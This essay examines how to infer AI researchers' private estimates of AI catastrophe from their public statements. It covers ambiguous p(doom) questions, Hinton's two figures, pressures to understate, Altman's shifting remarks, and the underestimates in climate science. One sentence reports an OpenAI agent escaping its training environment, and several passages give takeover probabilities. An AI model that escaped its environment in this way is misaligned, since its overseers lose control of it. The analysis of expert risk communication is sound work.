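# Inferring AI researchers' private estimates of catastrophe from what they say in public

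## What a stated probability of AI catastrophe refers to

AI researchers often say in public how likely they think it is that AI will lead to disaster for humanity. Some give a percentage, some warn in words, and some say there is little to fear. Governments, journalists and voters reasonably treat these statements as evidence, because researchers know the systems better than most people do. But a researcher may privately think the danger is greater or smaller than their public figure suggests, and even a candid figure may answer a different question from the one the reader has in mind.

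A *credence* is the probability a person gives to a claim, as a measure of how strongly they believe it. Someone who has a credence of 50% that a coin will land heads, and who cares only about average winnings, would pay up to $50 for a ticket that pays $100 if it does. A credence does not require a record of past cases, so researchers can have one about AI catastrophe even though it has never happened.

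*P(doom)* is the informal name for someone's probability that AI causes a catastrophe for humanity. It borrows the notation p(X), which means the probability of X. The term began as shorthand on the web forum LessWrong and reached the newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. People mean different events by "doom". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explained in September 2026 that some mean literal human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. A more careful term is *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. This term still covers two very different outcomes, since people might live on for a long time in a world that AI systems run.

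The published figures cover nearly the whole scale. Axios lists the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99% and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 10 to 25%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, gives no percentage there but calls doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. It helps to know what each estimate refers to before asking whether it is sincere.

### The steps between a belief and its reader

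A belief about AI catastrophe goes through roughly five steps before the public reads about it, and it can change at each one.

1. The researcher has to understand the question. "What is your p(doom)?" leaves open what counts as doom, by what date, and whether to assume that people will try to prevent it.
2. The researcher has to form a number. A few have worked one out from parts. Many have a feeling, which they turn into a percentage when somebody asks.
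3. The researcher decides whether to speak. Employers, colleagues and reputation all bear on that choice, and those who keep quiet leave nothing for the reader to find.
4. The researcher chooses words. "Over 10%", "10 to 20%", "not zero" and "a serious risk" could all come from a person whose credence is 15%.
5. Other people pass the statement on. Reporters and compilers of lists shorten it, and the event and the date are usually the first things to go.

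Errors in reporting an estimate are easy to find. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10% (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). About a week later, *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quoted his post correctly but then restated it as a chance of destruction "by 2030", which shortens the period from ten years to about four. The Chinese news report *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (凤凰网, 2026) attributed the same figure to Jacob Coxon, the departing Anthropic researcher whose resignation post Hubinger had been backing. Neither error looks deliberate.

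A researcher might hold something back or exaggerate when deciding whether to speak and when choosing words. Misunderstandings at the first two steps can arise without any motive.

### One belief, several honest numbers

Suppose a researcher is 80% sure that AI will surpass humans by 2100. If it does, she thinks there is a 25% chance that humans lose control of it, and if they lose control, a 50% chance that everyone dies. For simplicity, suppose also that any loss of control or extinction that followed would happen before 2100, and that she sees no other way for AI to lead to disaster.

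The probability that all three events happen is the product of the three numbers, each conditional on the earlier events. Her answer therefore depends on how many of the events she is asked to assume.

| Question | Calculation | Her honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.50 | 10% |
| Will humans lose control to AI by 2100? | 0.80 × 0.25 | 20% |
| If people build AI that surpasses them, will they lose control of it? | 0.25 | 25% |
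| If people build such AI, will it cause extinction? | 0.25 × 0.50 | 12.5% |

Her beliefs are the same in every row. An interviewer who asks only for her p(doom) could get any of these figures. If one interviewer got 10% and a later one got 25%, a reader might conclude that she had become more worried between the interviews, or that she was telling different audiences different things.

The time frame matters just as much. If she gives AI a 30% chance of surpassing humans within ten years and keeps her other two probabilities the same, her probability of extinction within the decade is 0.30 × 0.25 × 0.50, or a little under 4%, which is consistent with her 10% for the century.

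Researchers who disagree can also arrive at the same number by this arithmetic. A second researcher might think AI has only a 25% chance of surpassing humans by 2100, but that humans would then have an 80% chance of losing control. He would also answer 20% when asked about losing control by 2100. Yet he thinks building such a system would very probably be a disaster, while the first researcher thinks it would probably turn out all right, so they disagree sharply about whether to build it.

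Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later worked at the US AI Safety Institute, ran into this problem in 2023. (Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend.) He had quoted some numbers on a podcast and seen people misinterpret them, so that April he published a list of separate probabilities:

- He gave 22% to an AI takeover, meaning that AI systems which do not share human values end up governing the world. Of this, 15 points came from systems that humans build and 7 from still smarter systems that those AIs build later.
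- He gave 20% to most humans dying within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete. Takeover accounted for 11 points, and other causes, such as more destructive wars, for 9.
- He gave 46% to humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within the same ten years. This total adds the 22 points for takeover, the 9 for deaths from other causes, and 15 for other failures during rapid change, such as a permanent dystopia.

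Christiano's p(doom) in 2023 was 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on what the person asking meant by doom. Lists of estimates tend to give only one figure for him, 50%, which is close to the 46% he gave for the broadest definition. More than half of that 46% came from outcomes other than an AI takeover, including wars and bad collective decisions that he would not have described as death "from AI". His definition of takeover also did not require anyone to die.

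In the discussion that followed, Christiano also explained that his 15% for takeover by human-built systems assumed something he had not stated, that people would make the efforts he expected to prevent it. If nobody made any effort, he put the probability at about 50%, though he thought it unclear what "no effort" would mean, since companies have commercial reasons to want systems that do as they are told. Few researchers have explained as fully how much a single number leaves out, but these figures date from 2023 and should not be read as his current views.

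Some of the public disagreement about AI risk probably comes from mismatched questions, as Lohn (2026) suggests in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*. Lohn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also cites a study in which skeptics and concerned participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.1% and 25% respectively, a 250-fold difference. Changing the question moved the imaginary researcher's answer from 4% to 25%, a factor of about six. Mismatched questions can plausibly explain a gap of that size, but they are a poor explanation for a 250-fold gap, most of which is presumably real disagreement.

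### Geoffrey Hinton's two numbers

Even when the event and the date are fixed, a person can have two probabilities for it. Their *independent impression* comes from their own reasoning, before adjusting for what others think, and their *all-things-considered view* also gives weight to other people's opinions. A doctor may look at a scan and think cancer 70% likely, then learn that three good colleagues saw nothing wrong with it. Her independent impression is still 70%, but her all-things-considered view should be lower, and she should act on that one.

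Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI, has given both his own estimate and one that takes account of other people's opinions. Newspapers usually report his estimate as 10 to 20%. In a recorded question-and-answer session in June 2024 with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, he said about 38 minutes in that he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50%. He added, "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less." He said a plausible figure was 10 to 20%, taking account of the opinions of everybody he knew.

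A weighted average shows roughly how large this adjustment is. If Hinton's own impression is 50% and the other people he had in mind averaged 5%, he would have to give his own reasoning a weight of about 22% to end up at 15%. If they averaged 10%, that weight would fall to 12.5%. Hinton described no such formula and very likely used none. Still, his "10 to 20%" mostly reflects his impression of what his acquaintances think, rather than his own thinking about AI.

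Whether Hinton's public figure of 10 to 20% was less than honest depends on how he would bet after considering his colleagues' doubts, which is not clear from the recording. If he would bet at odds of about 15%, that is his credence, and the 50% describes how the arguments look to him before he allows for his own fallibility. If he would still bet at 50%, the 10 to 20% is a summary of other people's opinions that he offers in place of his own. His remark fits both readings, since "I actually think" suggests that he believes the higher number, while "the opinions of everybody I know" sounds like ordinary intellectual modesty.

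The distinction also matters when combining expert opinions. If ten researchers have each already moved toward the general view, averaging their answers counts that view ten times and gives little weight to their separate reasoning. Independent impressions are better evidence of what each person's own analysis implies, though the all-things-considered view is a better guide to what a person would act on.

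Hinton's public figure has stayed the same while the event it refers to has changed. TechSpot quotes him giving a 10 to 20% chance that AI systems "will take over". *We’re creating alien beings* (Constantin, 2026) reports the same range for AI wiping out humanity in the coming decades. According to 凤凰网, he broadly agreed with a claim of more than 10% within ten years on the BBC program *Newsnight* in September 2026. He said that 10% was a not unreasonable estimate and that his own time frame for such a disaster had shrunk from 30 to 50 years to perhaps ten or less.

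Takeover and extinction can have the same probability only if nearly every takeover kills everyone, and Hinton has not argued that in any of these remarks. A shorter time frame would normally also change the chance of disaster by a given date. The simplest explanation is that "10 to 20%" is a rough label for a danger he considers large but far from certain, and that he does not recalculate it each time the question changes. If so, the range is decent evidence that he takes the danger seriously, but weak evidence about which danger he means or when he expects it.

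### People who hold only a vague range

Many people have no precise number to disclose. Christiano wrote that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything new. He advised readers to treat his figures as having half a significant digit. One participant in the discussion of his list set aside 33% for events that fit none of the categories in use. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave 5 to 50% in October 2026. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, gave 10 to 90% in 2023.

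A person who says "10 to 90%" may be refusing to name a number, rejecting confidence in either direction, or allowing for several definitions of doom. Replacing a range like Leike's with its midpoint, 50%, attributes to the speaker a more definite belief than they stated.

Even a single number can hide how little evidence supports it. Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Asking how likely a star is on the next roll can mean several things that sound alike, and each has a different sensible answer. The evidence supports a star to the extent of 1/6, because you know that one of the six sides has one. A star is plausible to the extent of 4/6, because two sides are blank and up to four could have stars. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the probability is 1/3.

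Lohn proposes recording an expert's opinion as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that catastrophe will occur, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. For the die these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. You can recover the single probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two, which again gives 1/3.

Two experts can both say "25%" and mean different things. One has the triplet 0.25, 0.75 and 0. This person claims to have the matter fully worked out and is fairly confident that nothing terrible will happen. The other has 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, and so admits to knowing almost nothing, though the little evidence they have favors no catastrophe by three to one. Dividing as before gives 25% in both cases. The difference matters to a policymaker because the second expert could learn a great deal from more research, while the first could learn nothing.

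A defender of ordinary credences would say that 25% is still the right number for both experts, because both should accept the same bets today. On this view, the experts differ in how far new information would move their estimates, and an interviewer can ask about that. Lohn's practical advice is similar. He wants policymakers to also ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against. Those questions seem useful whatever one thinks of the mathematics, but interviewers who ask for a p(doom) seldom include them.

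### The objection that the numbers are guesses

These numbers may be too loose to take seriously. Many critics hold that a stated p(doom) is a guess presented as if it were science, and Hinton partly agrees. He told CNN, in remarks quoted by Axios, that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess" and reporting a gut feeling.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the academic version of the objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept that evidence about a catastrophe may come too late to be useful, but they argue that governments have to set priorities and do not spend much effort on the risk of an alien invasion either. They think forecasters of AI extinction have no special knowledge, evidence or models that make their hunches better than anyone else's, and that stating a hunch as a number makes speculation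 look like measurement.

The objection returned in September 2026, after the statements from Anthropic researchers. Shendruk, a data journalist, called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She wrote that estimates of the chance of rain rest on physics and long weather records, and estimates of the chance of dying in a plane crash on a century of aviation data, but AI extinction has no record, so the number rests on the speaker's reputation. Gold, a software engineer, argued in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that a percentage implies both expertise and evidence, and that the people offering one often have narrow experience in alignment and no background in how complex systems fail. He accepts that technical people can usefully put numbers on uncertain beliefs to compare and update them, but he objects to doing so in front of an audience that will hear "10%"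 as a finding.

There is no base rate for human extinction by AI, and nobody can build up a track record of predicting it. A researcher's estimate of 10% is therefore poor evidence that the true risk is near 10% rather than 2% or 40%.

The number still gives real, if coarse, information about what the researcher privately believes. Hinton told *Newsnight* that nobody knows how to make the estimate, but according to 凤凰网, he also said in that interview that a figure of 1% would be silly. He could not defend 10% against 15%, but his gut feeling does exclude some values. Christiano's numbers changed from day to day, but the parts of his list add up and show which outcomes worried him most. The objection would rule out learning anything from these figures only if people produced them at random, which does not seem to be true of the cases above.

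Katja Grace answers the objection differently. She leads the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, she gives two reasons to listen to guesses. First, they can refute the reassuring claim, often assumed or stated, that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. That claim is about what experts think rather than what will happen, and in the 2023 survey the median answer was 5% or higher on every version of the extinction question. Second, policy already rests on guesses. A government that decides to speed up a technology, or to regulate it carefully, is relying on some view of its benefits and harms, whether or not anyone writes that view down. Grace would rather have the stated guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever makes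 the decision.

The first of these arguments seems to me to avoid the forecasting problem entirely, because it works even if every respondent forecasts badly, so long as they meant their answers. The second is more open to dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that decision-makers are free to ignore a guess that has no evidence behind it, as they do with alien invasions. But Grace does not ask anyone to act on the exact figures. She calls them rough estimates, sees little reason to think them highly reliable, and suggests that the proper response is often urgent and more dedicated study. Both sides would object to a law that depended on whether the risk was 5% or 10%. They differ on whether widespread worry among researchers is reason enough to investigate. Grace has the better case on that question, since no comparable body of specialists is worried about aliens.

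The objection also applies to researchers and executives who are not worried. Constantin reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in September 2026 that Hinton's 10 to 20% was "not grounded on science". That may be so, but no scientific measurement supports a figure near zero either. LeCun says that any guess is a wild one, then gives no percentage but ranks doom as much less likely than nuclear war, which is itself a judgment of probability.

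In answer to Huang, Hinton said he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said nobody would board a bus after hearing that it had a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison works equally well at 5% or 30%, because it only requires a risk high enough that a sensible person would act. Gold would prefer researchers to give such warnings without a number. That would remove the false precision, but also most of the information a listener could use to tell one researcher's belief from another's. "A serious risk" would describe both the 10 to 20% that Hinton gives in public and the figure above 50% that he gave METR.

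## Why worried researchers may say less than they believe

Hinton explained the lower of his two numbers by citing other people's opinions. Worried researchers can also have practical reasons to say less than they believe. They may fear looking foolish, or want officials to keep listening to a modest proposal. Some have signed contracts or feel loyal to an employer, some don't want to frighten people, and some hope to do more good inside a company than by criticizing it. These reasons change what researchers say in different ways.

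### Four ways to understate a belief

Suppose a researcher privately gives existential catastrophe a 25% chance, and a senator invites her to talk about the dangers of AI. She could give him too mild an impression of her concern in four ways.

| What she does | What the senator hears | What he may get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lies | "I put the chance below 1%." | Her credence |
| Omits | She answers his questions about jobs, and extinction never comes up. | Whether she worries about extinction at all |
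| Hedges | "Experts disagree, and it is very hard to know." | How worried she is, since this would fit 1% or 60% |
| Chooses a safer topic | "AI could help terrorists make a bioweapon." | Which danger worries her most |

A researcher who wants to tell a senator less than she believes about AI catastrophe could lie, hedge, or talk about a safer topic that also worries her, such as bioweapons. Only lying requires her to say something false. Switching to the safer topic is probably the hardest to notice, because her worry is sincere and her remark sounds like a complete answer. If she hedges, the senator can at least tell that he could ask more.

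Real statements are harder to sort. At a Senate hearing in March 2023, Senator Gary Peters asked three witnesses about apocalyptic risks from AI. The first two played the idea down. The third, Jason Matheny, who then ran the research organization RAND, said he did not know. People who later argued about his answer online had the same recording but interpreted it differently. One thought the answer misrepresented his real views, another that he had avoided the question without lying, and a third that he was honestly unsure when such AI would arrive.

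### Looking serious and staying credible

The fear of looking unserious most affects people who need the good opinion of colleagues or officials, such as academics and policy advisers. It mainly changes their vocabulary and choice of topic. *You aren't in charge of the Overton window*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this fear among effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good. (The Overton window is the range of opinions considered acceptable in public debate.) For years, many of them thought that AI might end humanity but worried that saying so would sound alarmist. They talked about near-term harms and technical "alignment" instead, and wrote "global catastrophe" when they meant extinction. The essay's author admits to having blurred those two terms as well.

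The same author cautions that the movement was divided between very worried and less worried people, and that outsiders could not easily tell them apart. Some people who used mild words in old statements therefore meant exactly what they said.

Some people, mostly those who draft bills or advise governments, avoid mentioning drastic policies so that they stay credible when they argue for modest ones. Someone who wants a worldwide halt to AI development but thinks it impossible may argue only for safety tests, which she sincerely supports. A listener may conclude that she thinks tests would be enough, and so that the danger must be moderate. Her proposal is much better evidence of what she thinks a legislature might pass than of how likely she thinks a catastrophe is.

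### Contracts, loyalty and influence from inside

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the promise could lose the equity in the company that they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement and later said he had expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth.

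Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision allowing it to and was embarrassed by it. *Vox* then published company documents bearing his signature that gave OpenAI this power. Within days OpenAI dropped the provision from its exit papers and told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from their promise not to criticize the company, except where the company had made the same promise to them.

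In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, to give up such agreements and let staff raise concerns in public. Kokotajlo told *The New York Times* that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%.

A promise not to disparage OpenAI would have stopped a former employee from saying that he had watched the company prepare badly, but not obviously from giving his estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Such contracts therefore suppress the evidence behind an estimate more than the estimate itself, though a cautious person might well avoid the subject altogether. They also make silence hard to interpret. Before May 2024, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether a former employee was silent because he had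 no complaints or because he had signed such a promise.

Current employees may keep quiet even when no contract requires it, out of loyalty or because they hope to change the company from inside. Such employees tend to raise objections privately and, if they speak publicly, to criticize the industry rather than their employer. Jacob Coxon has said that his former colleagues at Anthropic soften their words. But Hubinger gave his figure of over 10% for human extinction while working there, so a job at a frontier lab does not reliably keep a worried researcher quiet.

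### Fear of causing panic

Officials, executives and famous scientists have the most reason to worry about causing panic, because they have large audiences. A speaker with this worry will usually add reassurance to a warning or leave out the worst case. In 2002, the sociologist Lee Clarke reviewed decades of disaster research and found that people rarely panic, even in fires and plane crashes. This suggests that the worry is often mistaken, but it can still keep someone quiet.

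There is little direct evidence that AI researchers hold back for this reason. Some have a related worry, more specific to AI, that describing a technology as powerful enough to end the world makes people want to build it. In February 2023 Altman credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI for two decades, with doing more than anyone else to speed up its development. A researcher who shared this worry might say less because the danger seemed so great.

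### Whether hiding a belief is lying

Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author who signed as Gabe attacked this whole pattern of behavior in October 2023, in an essay called *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. Leahy and Gabe had talked about pausing AI with investors, politicians and members of the AI safety community, and too many of them, they wrote, reasoned as follows:

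1. It would be good if progress toward human-level AI stopped, but that will not happen.
2. So it is better to argue for something feasible.
3. Anyone who states an extreme belief loses the influence needed to win the feasible policy.
4. So it is better to be tactical, while never saying anything strictly false.

They replied that knowingly misleading people by hiding a belief is lying, whatever the motive. They called it lying for personal gain because the people doing it wanted influence.

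Their second charge was that the tactic defeats itself. Politicians judge whether a view is reasonable partly by how many people express it. If most worried people publicly endorse a mild policy, the few who call for a halt look like a fringe, and speaking plainly becomes harder for everybody. Leahy and Gabe said this was already happening to them, as people kept telling them that most of the safety community disagreed with a halt. Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, in which a lab promises to add safeguards, or to stop, when its models reach certain dangerous abilities. They said that many supporters of these policies privately thought all such progress should stop, and they singled out Christiano for "the loudest silence".

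Many readers objected to the word "lying". One commented that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15, as long as they do not deny wanting $20. In a follow-up, *On lies and liars*, Gabe rejected the defense that lies of omission are not lies. A reader replied that nobody with finite time can avoid leaving things out.

A stronger reply was that the people accused often did not hold the belief attributed to them. Christiano wrote that he did not think he had ever hidden his views. He often said that building AI later and more slowly would reduce the risk, but he thought a pause would have significant drawbacks and be politically difficult, and he expected governments to need clearer evidence first. His record supports him, since he had published his list of probabilities six months earlier.

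Other commenters described beliefs that could lead a researcher to support scaling policies sincerely. One thought that such policies, if a regulator enforced them well, could bring the risk below 5%. Another said that most serious safety researchers he heard from would like to shut everything down, but that they feared a failed attempt might make extinction more likely.

Leahy and Gabe relied on private conversations that nobody else can check, so it is hard to say how many people fit their description. Some probably did, because several commenters recognized the behavior even though they disliked the accusation. Their definition is useful for judging statements, even if "lying" is too strong a word. A reader trying to infer someone's credence needs to know whether a statement would predictably mislead, but doesn't need to assign blame. However, a researcher's support for a mild policy does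 not show that they are hiding support for a drastic one.

### Speaking plainly, and the case for tact

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares (2025) made a friendlier version of the argument. Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was then about to publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. He thinks listeners notice when a speaker is embarrassed by a belief and treat the belief as embarrassing too. At a dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official described much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping out humanity in a process that could start within three years.

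Soares's other evidence came from asking people to endorse the book. Of about seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. He also disclosed that most people who work in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, though some officials praised the book privately. The endorsements show that an author can give a blunt warning and still get a hearing. They are weaker evidence about whether bluntness gets laws passed.

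Soares advised the drafters of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, to write openly about extinction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. Soares believes that because it asked mainly for annual safety reports, politicians thought the danger was ordinary and suspected a plot to protect large companies. A friend of his who helped write the bill drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly weaker version might have become law. Soares admits that the veto is consistent with both explanations.

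Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety group Redwood Research, made the best case for tact in the discussion below Soares's essay. He agreed that people should state their concerns plainly, but he thought it was a mistake to treat a claim as obvious when the audience does not find it obvious, because listeners then wonder whether the speaker considers them stupid and lose an easy opening to say why they disagree. He also doubted that a stronger SB 1047 could have passed, since he could not think of anyone who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it. The AI companies and investors who lobbied against it certainly would not have. He thought people in Washington became more receptive almost entirely because AI improved.

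Another commenter, speaking for people with a credence of about 25%, said that he could not honestly announce "this should stop" because he thought many of the ways a campaign to stop AI might succeed would leave the world worse off.

The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Soares is happy for a speaker to tell a senator politely that the senator need not agree, and Shlegeris does not defend concealing a credence. They disagree about which claims to put first and what to write into a bill. *You aren't in charge of the Overton window* makes a practical case for plain speech. Someone who understates a belief for strategic reasons is relying on a prediction of how allies, opponents and the press will react to one another over several years, which almost nobody can make. The author allows that the calculation may be different in legislation and diplomacy, where Shlegeris's argument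 is strongest.

### Sam Altman's statements from 2015 to 2026

Altman is an executive rather than a researcher, but he has spoken to very different audiences about AI catastrophe for more than a decade. In February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In January 2023, he told an interviewer that the bad case was "lights out for all of us".

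That May, Senator Richard Blumenthal read the 2015 sentence back to Altman at a Senate hearing, suggested that he might have had jobs in mind, and asked for his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs. When another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman said that the industry could cause significant harm to the world and that the technology could go "quite wrong". He also asked Congress to create an agency to license powerful models. Two weeks later he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

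His belief probably did not change much in two weeks. The setting better explains the difference, because a senator had offered him a safer topic and he took it.

Sam Altman asked for licensing in 2023, but in May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee, at a hearing about winning the AI race, that requiring government approval before companies release powerful models would be "disastrous". He could have changed his position without becoming less worried. By then licensing would have slowed OpenAI's products, the committee was mainly interested in competition with China, and he may have concluded that a licensing agency would work badly.

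In 2026 his tone moved again, several times:

- In July he would not put a number on AI wiping out humanity, and said that it probably would not, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026).
- In August he stressed a different danger, that a handful of companies or people would control AI, as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered...* (2026) reported.
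- In September, days after Coxon's resignation, he told Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, that no gamble with humanity was acceptable and that he would defy his investors if he had to stop development.
- In October he said that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits, though not a serious loss of control, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*.

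On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and Brockman, the company's president, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with proof of safeguards before each step up. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that they wrote they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had emphasized that stopping anyone from building it would be risky and difficult. The positions are compatible, because a person can be willing to give something up while doubting that others will. The new post also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

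Altman had reason to become more worried that autumn, since an OpenAI agent had escaped from its training environment in September. But he also had other reasons to endorse shared limits. The public had become much more alarmed, OpenAI was preparing to sell shares, and the limits would hold back its competitors too. The proposal does not say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it, so endorsing it committed him to little. Constantin considers OpenAI's decision in September to pause training and testing of its most capable models better evidence of concern, if the pause had the "real competitive cost" that the company describes. The November post may not match either man's exact view, because Altman had said twelve days earlier that he and Brockman disagreed about the risks (EconoTimes, *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance*, 2026).

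Altman could have held a constant credence of 10% and still said almost everything in this record. Someone with that credence could think that AI may be the greatest threat to humanity but probably won't kill everyone, and could oppose licensing in one year and propose limits in another. The record would fit about as well with a credence that fell from 30% to 2% and then rose again. Altman's changes of tone are therefore poor evidence that his beliefs changed, and an interviewer could learn more by asking him the same precise question every year.

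### The precedent of climate science

Climate scientists have studied their own understatement more closely than AI researchers have. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), James Hansen, a leading NASA climate scientist, argued that his colleagues were failing to convey how much the sea might rise if the ice sheets broke up. A lawyer had once challenged him to name a glaciologist who publicly agreed that the sea would probably rise more than a meter this century. He could not think of one, although scientists in the field had expressed deep concern to him in conversation and by email. He also recalled that after John Mercer warned in 1978 that the West Antarctic ice sheet might collapse, the scientists who urged caution seemed to have more success getting research funding.

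In 2013, Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues compared past climate projections, especially those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, with later observations. They found more underestimates than overestimates. Sea level, for instance, had risen by about 3.3 millimeters a year since the early 1990s, while the panel's best estimate in 2001 had been under 2. They called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama" and suggested that it comes from the norms of science. Scientists admire restraint and distrust emotion, so they demand stronger evidence for a dramatic result than for a dull one.

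A researcher who fears no one and has no plan to understate a danger can still do so by leaving out whatever nobody can yet calculate. The IPCC's 2007 projection of 18 to 59 centimeters of sea level rise excluded any future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets, because the models could not simulate it. The report stated the exclusion, but many readers remembered only the range. An AI researcher who discusses only the failures that laboratories have already measured would understate the total risk in the same way.

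But neither work measures a gap between private and public belief. A projection can turn out too low because scientists held back or because they did not know enough, and comparing it with observations does not show which. Hansen's private conversations are more direct evidence, but he is the only source for them and was already convinced. The IPCC also writes by committee, which favors cautious wording, whereas an AI researcher can quickly post a number online. Forecasts of human extinction also cannot be checked against the outcome, as climate projections can.

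Hansen's own numbers give us reason not to assume that the boldest speaker is closest to the truth. To show what a breakup of the ice sheets could do, he described a case in which their contribution to sea level rise doubled every decade, raising the sea by about five meters this century. In 2021 the IPCC put the likely rise by 2100 at 0.63 to 1.01 meters under very high emissions, and said it could not rule out a rise approaching two meters. These figures are well above its 2007 range, as Hansen had expected, but far below five meters.

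## How individual caution can hide a shared view

A researcher who keeps quiet about AI catastrophe also gives her colleagues less evidence of what their peers think. If enough people do this, even a lab's own staff can come to believe that hardly anyone there is worried when most of them are.

### Preference falsification and pluralistic ignorance

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term *preference falsification* for when social pressure leads people to publicly express a view they don't hold. In his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, he described people as weighing the discomfort of not speaking their mind against rewards and punishments from others. Those rewards and punishments depend on how many people already take each side in public, so people may keep an opinion to themselves mainly because few others voice it.

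*Pluralistic ignorance* occurs when many people share a view but each wrongly thinks that few others do. Preference falsification often causes it, but either can occur without the other. Colleagues who never discuss a subject may misjudge one another's views even though none of them has misrepresented their own. Citizens of a dictatorship may all praise the leader while knowing that nobody means it.

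Researchers detect pluralistic ignorance by asking people for their own view and for a guess about everyone else's. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott did this in a 2020 study of 500 young married men in Saudi Arabia. About 87% privately agreed that women should be able to work outside the home, and most of the men underestimated how many others agreed. The economists then told a random half of them the true figure. About 32% of those men signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the rest.

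Suppose 60 of 100 researchers at a frontier lab privately put the chance of extinction above 10%, but each has heard only two or three colleagues say so. Each may conclude that few colleagues share her view and soften her own remarks, which gives the other 59 the same false impression.

### Granovetter's threshold model

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of how such a silence can end suddenly. His main example was a riot, but the model applies to any act that feels safer when others are doing it too. Each person has a *threshold*, the number of others who must act before that person will.

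Suppose 100 researchers are each willing to say publicly that AI could end humanity once a certain number of the others have said so. That number, their threshold, is 0 for one researcher, who will speak whatever the others do. It is 1 for another, 2 for another, and so on up to 99. The first person speaks, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 1. Two people have now spoken, so the person with a threshold of 2 joins them. This continues until all 100 have spoken.

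Suppose the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, and everyone else's threshold stayed the same. Only the first person would speak, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two others to speak.

A journalist would report open alarm at the first lab and one eccentric at the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same in both and the hundredth differs by only a single step.

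Let F(n) be the number of people whose threshold is n or less. Once n people have spoken, F(n) are willing to, so more people speak as long as F(n) is greater than n, and the process stops when the two are equal. In the first group, F(n) is n + 1 until everyone has spoken, but in the second, F(1) is 1, so the process stops after one person speaks.

Granovetter also tried a more natural crowd of 100, with thresholds that followed a bell curve around an average of 25. When the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the thresholds vary, was about 12.2, only six people ended up acting. With very slightly more variation, nearly everyone did, although the average threshold was still 25.

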